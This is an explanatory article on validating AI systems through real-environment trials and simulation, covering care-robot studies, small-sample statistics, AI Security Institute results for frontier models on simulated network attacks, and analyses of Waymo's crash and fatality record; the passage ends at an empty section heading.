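# Real-environment trials and simulation in validating AI systems: cost, hazard and small samples

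## Two ways to test an AI system: real trials and simulation

Validation means checking that a finished system does what it should in the setting where people will use it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from self-driving cars to diagnostic software, have two main ways to do this. In a trial, they put the complete system into its intended environment, or a close physical copy, and watch how it performs. In a simulation, they use a clearly artificial environment that imitates the intended one, often a computer program but sometimes a laboratory room with a few props. Trials are usually slow and costly, and some are dangerous. Simulation is faster and safer, but a system that does well in it can still perform badly in the real world.

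A European project called SocialRobot tested a robot for elderly people both in real trials and in simulation. The robot has a wheeled base, a body and a head, and it navigates with a depth camera and a laser range finder. Portugal, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *SocialRobot*, describe a nine-step test scenario. The robot drives to a given room, approaches a person and recognises their face. It looks up whether the person has medicine to take or an activity planned, asks a question, estimates the emotion in the answer, suggests something to do, and returns to its previous task.

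Portugal, Alvito and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Deployment of a Service Robot*, first tested their robot in what they call a semi-controlled scenario, then took it to a care centre in the Dutch town of Sittard for a week. The residents mostly liked it, but one fault appeared only after the laboratory stage. When the robot said "touch me", meaning its screen, people touched it anywhere. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, cite this as a warning that a carelessly designed test environment can give a false impression of how well a system works. They do not explain why the laboratory tests missed the fault, but perhaps the people there already knew where the screen was.

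### Validation, verification and test scores

Suppose the robot's specification had required it to say "touch me" after recognising a face. A robot that did so would pass verification, which means checking a product against its specification. It would still fail validation, because residents could not use it as its designers intended. Myllyaho and colleagues define validation as checking whether a product meets the true needs of the people it serves, following a standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

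Machine-learning researchers use the word "validation" more narrowly. It often means holding back part of the data during training, then scoring the model on that part to see whether what it learned carries over to new examples. A good score is useful, but it concerns one component, on data collected beforehand. It doesn't show what happens when a camera gets dirty or a user misreads the screen. The model with the best score also may not make the best system. Myllyaho and colleagues cite work on self-configuring software in which a less accurate model did better than more accurate ones once the researchers chose a more suitable measure of success.

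Medicine separates the two kinds of checking. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021), a synthesis of guidance on health systems, begins with scoring on held-out data. A later, prospective stage tests the system on new cases with the variety of ordinary clinical practice. In this framework, a randomised controlled trial ideally follows, although this may not always be possible.

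Recent software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have a new form of the same problem. Researchers interviewed 18 specialists for *VITAL* (2026), a framework for such agents in drug development, and the first main finding was that checking outputs one at a time is not enough. An agent that helps design a clinical trial may correctly calculate how many patients the trial needs but still make an unsuitable overall recommendation because it gave too little weight to the burden on those patients.

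A conventional software test feeds in a fixed input and compares the output with the one right answer. This is not enough for a self-driving car, which meets an enormous number of inputs on a single journey, most of which allow several acceptable responses and several bad ones. Nobody can write down the correct answer in advance, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. Testers can instead put the system in a situation and judge how it behaves, so it matters a great deal how much of the situation is real.

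### Five forms of test

Myllyaho and colleagues sorted the tests they found in the research literature into categories, including three forms of simulation and two forms of trial. These five forms differ in how much of the system and how much of its surroundings the testers replace with stand-ins.

In a **fully virtual simulation**, only the software is real. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, tested controllers for autonomous cars this way. They filled a virtual road with modelled drivers who choose their manoeuvres by anticipating what the others will do. The controller being tested drives one virtual car on that road, and the simulator reports whenever the car breaks a safety rule. They used this set-up to compare two controllers and to tune the settings of one. They worked virtually because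 calibrating a controller in real traffic takes hundreds of thousands of miles of driving. Other teams generate test situations automatically from a structured description of roads and traffic, or inject faults into the software to find its weakest parts. Nobody gets hurt in these tests, but the road, the other drivers, the sensors and the car's own body are all modelled. It is hard to prove that the modelled drivers don't give way more readily than real ones, and if they do, a clean safety record means little.

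**Hardware-in-the-loop** simulation includes some physical parts. In one set-up that the review describes, a traffic simulator supplied the road, a physical steering wheel turned in response to the resulting commands, and the researchers used the wheel's angle to judge whether the system was keeping its lane. To test software that estimates the depth of microscopic robots, another team made 3D-printed stand-ins and passed pictures of them through the actual microscope instead of feeding the images straight to the program. Such tests can expose faults that arise only when hardware and software interact, and testers don't need to model the physical parts they include. However, the scene is still artificial, and any components left out must still be simulated. The method makes little sense for a program with no physical parts.

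In a **system-in-the-loop** simulation, the whole physical machine operates in artificial surroundings. One drone hovered in a laboratory while it followed a virtual cow across a virtual landscape, and the simulator copied the drone's real movements into the scene. A mining research centre built a physical test site with the difficulties a robot would meet in a stope, the cavity miners leave as they extract ore. The robot was easier to observe there than underground. Myllyaho and colleagues also include the first tests of the SocialRobot machine, which carried out its real errands but without the obstacles and noise of a care centre. The abbreviation SIL causes confusion because in industry it often stands for software-in-the-loop, which is much closer to a fully virtual simulation because the control software runs against simulated inputs with no hardware.

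A **trial in a mock environment** uses the complete system in a replica of the place it will work in. The review's example is a phone application that monitors a student's heartbeat and picks music to help with studying. Students tried it in a laboratory. The application did its real job and the students really studied, but in a strange room and perhaps at a time when they would rather have been doing something else. That matters for software that responds to people's emotions. *Robotic Services Acceptance in Smart Environments With Older Adults* reports experiments in which older people came to a laboratory in Peccioli, Italy, to use three robots in domestic, shared-building and outdoor settings. They first watched a video tutorial and received written descriptions of the tasks, so a prompt like "touch me" would probably have misled fewer of them.

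The people in a trial can also be stand-ins for the intended users. *Development and Usability Validation of a Social Robot Platform* describes a robot for elder-care facilities whose first testers were 38 staff members of a technology centre, with an average age of 38. The robot went to a care facility only in the second phase.

The last form is the **trial in a real environment**, where the system works as it would in actual use. It is the only one of the five forms that tests every component, and every link between components and users, under roughly normal conditions. The organisers still shape what happens. Mwamba, Fourie and van den Heever (2019), in *PANDAS*, built a game to help screen children for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Children played it, the application used the game data and an instructor's observations to predict whether each child had ADHD, and the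 researchers compared the predictions with medical diagnoses. They selected the children to include some with ADHD and some without. This was sensible, but such a group may not resemble a South African classroom, where, according to the paper, about one child in ten has ADHD.

The distinctions between these forms are blurry. Myllyaho and colleagues concede that telling a system-in-the-loop simulation from a trial in a mock environment can be arbitrary. Their criterion is whether the surroundings are meant to replicate the real place or only some of its features. Robot researchers often use more than one form in the same project. Caleb-Solly, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, reports on evaluations of a robot called Kompaï in a laboratory arranged as a studio apartment, in a British care home, and in the home of an older couple in the Netherlands.

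### What researchers did in practice

The review covers research practice up to early 2020. Its searches, between November 2019 and March 2020, found 1,164 papers, of which 90 were selected. Of those, 42 used only trials and 20 used only simulation. Another 13 only scored the model, and two relied on the opinion of outside experts, such as fire officers who talked through example scenarios for an emergency planning tool. The remaining 13 combined several methods, always including a trial.

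The 90 papers are a favourable selection, because the reviewers excluded papers with heavily simplified set-ups. Even so, the reviewers rated the setting as realistic but not real in 72% of cases, and only 3% of the papers described a system in active industrial use. The review therefore does not show that most AI systems of the time went through a serious field test. In addition, 76 of the 90 papers did not discuss the validity of their own results.

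They write that even otherwise well-constructed studies, such as the one of the ADHD game, relied on very small samples. They suggest that some systems are too laborious or too hazardous to test by trial, and that a large enough trial of others is infeasible. This is conjecture, since they did not ask the researchers concerned. Evidence from care homes supports at least the point about labour. In *Human-Robot User Studies in Eldercare*, Heerink, Kröse and colleagues concluded from two experiments in nursing homes that such work demands very strict organisation, the full cooperation of the nursing staff and extreme care in informing the participants.

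However, Myllyaho and colleagues point out that a trial can cost less than building a good simulator when the intended environment is simple. One system in their collection estimates the chlorophyll in fresh-cut rocket leaves without touching them. Its developers tested it on real leaves, and would probably have gained little from simulating them. A trial also removes the doubt that a system succeeded only because the simulator was inaccurate.

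### Runs, samples and failure rates

A run is one repetition of a test, real or simulated. Suppose testers send a care robot to find a named resident 40 times, and it fails twice. The sample size is 40 runs, and the observed failure rate is two in 40, or 5%. The care home wants to know the true failure rate, which is the share of attempts that would fail over months of use. Nobody can observe that rate directly. The 5% is an estimate of it, and another 40 runs would probably give a different one. With fewer runs, the estimate can be further from the true rate.

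Testers also have to decide what to count. *MobiKa* (2019) describes a low-cost robot that approached eight care-home residents with dementia to encourage them to take part in activities. If such a robot approached each of eight people ten times, there would be 80 runs. Eighty might be a fair sample size for testing whether the robot can stop at the right distance. The sample size for testing whether people with dementia find it frightening is closer to eight, because ten approaches to the same person reveal little about anybody else. *MobiKa* reports questionnaire results from four elderly people and three care workers. All seven judged the robot's speed and way of approaching to be adequate, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

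A few runs can be enough for some purposes. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, an interview study with nursing assistants, one said that a detail or two shows whether a robot is really useful, for instance when it has to help turn an older adult in bed. This seems right for spotting a useless robot. But if the robot manages the turn, the nursing assistant learns that it can do the task and very little about how often it will fail.

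A failure rate also means little without the conditions that produced it. If the SocialRobot team had repeated its laboratory scenario a thousand times with colleagues who knew the machine, it would have had an excellent estimate of how often the robot fails with those colleagues in that room, but it might well have recorded no trouble with the "touch me" prompt. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise for the situation under test, but it doesn't make that situation more like a care home.

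## What a handful of runs can show

### Tests without a single failure

A care robot that completes 20 errands without a failure may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate were 5%, it would complete all 20 without a failure 36% of the time.

How high could the true failure rate be? Call it p. Each run then succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one is no guide to the result of another, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

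(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, the limit is 13.9%. Testers call it a 95% limit because this method sets it too low in at most 5% of tests.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three | Chance that a system with a 5% failure rate has a clean test |
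|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | under 0.001% |

Robot trials mostly fall in the upper rows of the table. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies test a policy, the learned program that chooses a robot's actions, on about 20 to 40 real runs. Even if every run succeeds, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% after 20 runs, or 7% after 40. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 with one. Fatal crashes are far rarer, so by the same arithmetic, ruling out all but a very low rate takes an enormous number of miles.

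### Exact intervals for mixed results

Most tests end with some successes and some failures. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the company Anthropic, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports that the model finished 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which is a version of the same model saved later in its development. This one finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

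The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends the reasoning about clean tests to give a range for a checkpoint's true success rate. When a checkpoint succeeds in three of ten runs, the observed rate is 30%. The upper limit for the true rate is about 65%, where three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is about 7%, where three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time.

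In general, with s successes in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.025, summing over k from 0 to s

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. The lower limit solves the same equation with the sum running from s to n. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses these probabilities directly, without an approximation. It splits the 5% between its two ends, whereas the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end.

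AISI's earlier checkpoint therefore has an interval from about 7% to 65%, and the later one from about 26% to 88%. Ten attempts are too few to show whether the earlier checkpoint takes over the network about once in 15 attempts (7%) or most of the time (65%).

### Why ordinary error bars fail on small tests

Tests of language models have often come without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate them with standard statistical methods and how to report results with less noise. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, so about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a success rate r observed over n runs, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n).

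The standard error formula can mislead when there are few runs. If a robot completes all 20 errands, r is 1 and the standard error is zero, even though 20 successes don't rule out future failures. If it fails in 2 of 40, the formula gives a failure rate between −2% and 12%, while the exact interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. The approximation therefore includes impossible negative rates and leaves out plausible rates between 12% and 17%.

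Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test in which language models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. To measure how often the usual error bars miss the true success rate, they then generated 80,000 artificial sets of results from rates they had chosen, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set. Even with 100 questions, the supposedly 95% error bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. They missed it more often in smaller sets.

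They don't recommend the exact interval either, since it is usually wider than it needs to be. They prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible and updates on the results. For 3 successes in 10, both give about 11% to 60%, which is a little narrower than the exact interval, but the difference would hardly change anyone's opinion of the model.

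### Comparing two systems

The later checkpoint succeeded in six of 10 attempts to attack networks and the earlier one in three of 10, but these runs alone do not show an improvement. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints are equally good. Together they had nine successes in 20 attempts. If one deals nine successes at random over the 20 attempts, the split is five to four in 63% of deals and at least as uneven as six to three in the other 37%. The p-value is therefore 0.37, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. To reach that threshold against 3 of 10, the later checkpoint would have needed 9 of 10.

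Such a small test was never likely to succeed. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, which would be a large improvement, two sets of ten attempts would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Researchers often aim for 80% power. A normal approximation gives the number of runs that each system needs:

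n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. A team needs about 90 runs of each system to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 70%, and about 290 of each to distinguish 70% from 80%. The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, and somewhat more with Fisher's test, which is conservative in small samples. These figures assume that the team fixes the number of runs in advance. There are also methods for stopping early, and AISI has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

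Badithela and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real runs, which they consider too few for statistically significant conclusions. This is slightly too strong, because with 30 runs per policy, a team has a good chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to a little over 80%. But they are right about improvements of 10 or 20 percentage points, which a team could easily miss, or see by chance when there is none.

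### Missed and exaggerated differences

The checkpoints may still differ in quality despite the p-value of 0.37. The hybrid score interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 12 points worse to 60 points better for the later checkpoint, a range that includes both no change and a large improvement. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives about a 90% probability that the later checkpoint has the higher success rate. That figure is probably a bit high, because the method assumes that the two rates are unrelated beforehand, and two versions of the same model are presumably quite similar.

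Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The later checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network, which the earlier one could not complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and judged the later version "much stronger" than the earlier one. This evidence isn't fully independent, because AISI's simulated networks were among the fifteen tests. Still, it would probably have been wrong to read the non-significant result as "no difference".

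Equal scores can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts on the first network, as did the earlier Mythos checkpoint. But the true success rate of either could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the two rates may be far apart. A team trying to show that two systems perform equally well should first decide how large a difference it can tolerate, then collect enough runs that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

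Small tests can also exaggerate a difference. With ten runs per system, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if one system has at least five more successes than the other. If the true improvement is 30 percentage points, most ten-run comparisons will miss it, and any that find a significant improvement will estimate it at 50 points or more. If researchers mainly publish their significant results, then even without any cheating, the published improvements will come disproportionately from lucky runs, and a larger repeat will tend to find a smaller effect.

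### When 20 runs count as eight

Every calculation so far has assumed that runs are independent. But a team may have a robot attempt five tasks four times each and report a sample size of 20. The repeats add less information than new tasks would, as with repeated approaches to the same care-home resident.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is zero when repeats of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and one when every repeat of a task gives the same result. With m runs per task, the design effect is

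1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For four runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 20 runs are worth eight. More repeats hardly help. With 100 runs of each task, the team would have 500 runs that are worth slightly less than ten, whereas 20 different tasks run once each would be worth 20. This applies when the team wants to know how the robot handles such tasks in general. If it only cares about these five, repeating them is perfectly sensible.

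Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on real results. One test set contains school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so by the formula these 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

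The textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The prediction was too low because 100 templates made up a good part of the limited supply, which made those scores unusually stable. With a correction for this, the prediction was almost exact. Qiu also looked at coding tasks from 12 software projects, where the correlation was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth only about 26 tasks drawn at random. A team therefore can't assume a standard value for the correlation and needs to estimate it from a pilot study or earlier results.

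Miller recommended error bars that allow for such groups, but these need a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that these error bars too were unreliable on small sets. Results from a single group can't show how much groups differ. AISI's ten attempts were all on one network, so the interval from 7% to 65% applies to that network and may be quite wrong for another.

AISI has the same difficulty with its shorter exercises, each of which tests a narrower skill. Only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six are treated as a random sample of long tasks, the upper limit for a test with no failures allows the model to fail on up to 39% of similar tasks. Repeating the same six would not lower that limit. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

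### When a few runs are enough

Small trials can settle some questions. If a manufacturer claims that its robot never drops a patient, one drop refutes the claim. If it claims at most one drop in 10,000 lifts, and the robot drops someone during the first 20, either the claim is wrong or something happened that had only about a 0.2% chance. Design faults can be even easier to find. The SocialRobot team found the "touch me" problem within a week, without estimating how often it occurred.

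The same logic applies to dangerous abilities, except that one success is enough to show that a model has the ability. No model had finished AISI's 32-step attack before Mythos Preview, and its three successes in ten runs proved that a model could. For a government worried about attackers, this may matter more than the exact rate, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that the model couldn't finish the attack, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten runs about 6% of the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses only five runs on the same network, so a model that failed all five could still have a success rate of up to 45%.

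A few runs can also reveal a large difference between models. Later in 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that AISI says has stronger security controls and "no deliberately planted route to compromise" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only three attempts, Fisher's test comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra would give a p-value of about 0.002, so 12 runs were enough to show that the newer model was better at this exercise.

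The runs were less conclusive about reliability. The exact interval for 12 successes in 12 runs starts at 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run. The interval starts at 72% if that run is left out and at 62% if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable because the model didn't cause the problem, but in such a small sample one decision like this can move the lower bound by ten points.

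A wrongly configured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step AISI had meant to require, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). All 23 completed runs had this advantage, so their success rate applies to an easier attack than the one AISI meant to test.

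## Rare failures: how much driving would show that a car is safe

### Three calculations from 2016

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At this rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to account for one death.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without killing anyone. At the human rate, one would expect only 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the record was almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

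The first calculation assumes that the cars never kill anyone. It uses the same upper limit as for a care robot with no failed errands, except that each mile counts as a run:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

A safe car could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human one, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even at a tenth of the human rate, it would fail about a quarter of the time. When somebody dies, the testers need more miles, enough that the human rate would produce so few deaths only 5% of the time:

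Σ e^(−np) (np)^i / i! = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here k is the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock print a version of this formula but don't work out any examples. It gives these distances:

| Deaths during the test | Miles that would show a rate no worse than the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The team has to choose the distance in advance. If it plans 275 million miles and extends the test to 435 million after one death, a car that is only as safe as a human driver will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

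Their second calculation gives the number of miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. The number of deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about its square root, so the 95% interval around x deaths extends by 1.96√x either way. For this to be 20% of x, there must be (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. A car ten times safer would need 88 billion miles, because deaths would occur less often.

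The third calculation is for a car that is 20% safer than human drivers and a team that wants to prove it:

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the car's rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the team tests only for an improvement. The power is again 80%. The team would need 11 billion miles of driving, which would take about 500 years. With 5 billion miles, it would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were 5% safer, the team would need 215 billion miles.

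This formula relies on the bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than about 30 expected deaths, so it is unreliable for large improvements. For a car that is 80% safer, it gives 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a car with a perfect record would need 275 million. An exact calculation shows that proving an 80% improvement would take about 580 million miles.

The number of years needed depends on fleet size. Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected on a mailing list that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND's question was whether to allow large-scale operation in the first place, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already operating on a large scale.

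Injuries are much easier to study than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles.

### Two analyses of Waymo's crashes

Waymo, a Google-owned company that runs driverless taxis, now has enough miles for some of these comparisons. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's online safety data. In the same areas, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo reports 55 fewer (a 95% reduction), which leaves about three. The exact interval around three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the figure of 58 is right, the true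 reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

The reduction is 82% for injuries of any severity. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at only 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction.

The company did these calculations itself, but it takes the crash data from reports it must file with the federal government, and it lets other researchers download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did a separate analysis.

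Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 977 crashes that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads or under manual control, and some that were not actual crashes, which left 736. Many of these were trivial, because companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

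Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. By city, it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, or 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This result is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. The exact interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate, so we can't tell from this result whether Waymo is worse than human drivers in Austin.

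Reading descriptions to decide what people would have reported is subjective. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe", which biased the comparison against Waymo, and police involvement appears in the federal reports for only about two thirds of the crashes that the team marked "yes". Other differences favour Waymo. Nearly half of its 64 crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, which suggests that it drove more on slow roads. Nearly half of the Waymo cars were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

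The human benchmark is harder to establish than Waymo's crash rate. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are often dense and dangerous, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Both adjustments are reasonable. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was about 76% lower than even the lower benchmark, so the choice of benchmark doesn't reverse the result here, though it could easily do so in a closer comparison.

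### Deaths in crashes with Waymo cars

Neither analysis tests whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. But human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had about a one in three chance of driving its 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

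At least three fatal crashes have happened since. The first killed one person in San Francisco, in a collision between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The website Humanoid Liability dates it to January 2025. In Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died after being thrown into the road. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026. The 271.3 million miles don't include that crash, because they were driven earlier and in five other cities, so they probably include two fatal crashes.

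At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over this distance. There were two, but with two deaths it would take 578 million miles to show that Waymo is no worse than human drivers. At the rate from Teoh and colleagues' figures, one would expect six fatal crashes. Two or fewer would then happen by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, and 286 million miles would be enough if Waymo had no further fatal crash. It would reach that total with less than another month of driving in the five cities.

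The second benchmark is probably fairer, because it counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes and leaves out motorways. It is still rough, because it includes motorcycles and lorries and doesn't weight each city by its share of Waymo's mileage. The conclusion is not yet firm, because it depends so heavily on which benchmark is used.

Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes. But many human drivers in fatal crashes aren't at fault either, so excluding these three would be fair only if blameless drivers were also removed from the human benchmark, which may not be easy to do with police databases.

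The record on serious injuries doesn't settle the question of deaths either. Among human drivers, very roughly one in ten crashes that cause serious injury or death is fatal. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, so the three probably include both fatal ones. Such a high share of fatal crashes could be bad luck, but it would be unwise to infer from 95% fewer serious crashes that deaths have fallen as much. Two fatal crashes against an expected six is a reduction of only two thirds.

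### Why passing 275 million miles does not settle the matter

Waymo has almost certainly driven more than 275 million miles by now. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million to the end of March, and its cars probably added about 50 million in the next three months, as many as in the whole IIHS study. The hundred cars in RAND's example would need more than two years to drive those 50 million miles. At Waymo's pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 44 years.

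RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, but people have died in crashes involving Waymos. The comparison would be difficult even without those deaths.

RAND's benchmark covers all American roads, including motorways and snowy ones, but Waymo's published comparison covers only ordinary streets in five cities with hardly any snow. California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways after a string of incidents, and the company has suspended motorway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that self-driving cars are probably safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

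The calculation also assumes one unchanging system, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles in four cities up to December 2025. The total for the same cities had reached about 263 million by June 2026, so more than a third of the miles came in the last six months. An assessor who counted only those 92 million miles would expect one death under the RAND benchmark, so a record of no deaths would be very weak evidence that the car is safe.

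Waymo argues that researchers often combine different versions of a safety technology, for example when they estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Combining versions is sensible for estimating how many injuries the technology has prevented so far, but less helpful for judging whether last week's software update is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests of each release for that.

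It is hard to tell from the raw crash reports how much the system has improved. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of the drop may be real improvement, but in June 2025 the government stopped requiring companies to report many minor crashes, a change that Teoh and colleagues expected to cut the number of reports drastically.

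Waymo also collected most of this evidence after it had started carrying passengers. Strigini compares the problem to approving a new airliner. Past records show that most large airliners turned out to be safe, but the regulator must decide whether this new type will be too, or will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers find the fault. Waymo's record is useful to a city deciding whether to admit its taxis now, but it didn't exist in 2016, and people on the road bore whatever risk there was while Waymo gathered it.

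### One failure in a billion hours

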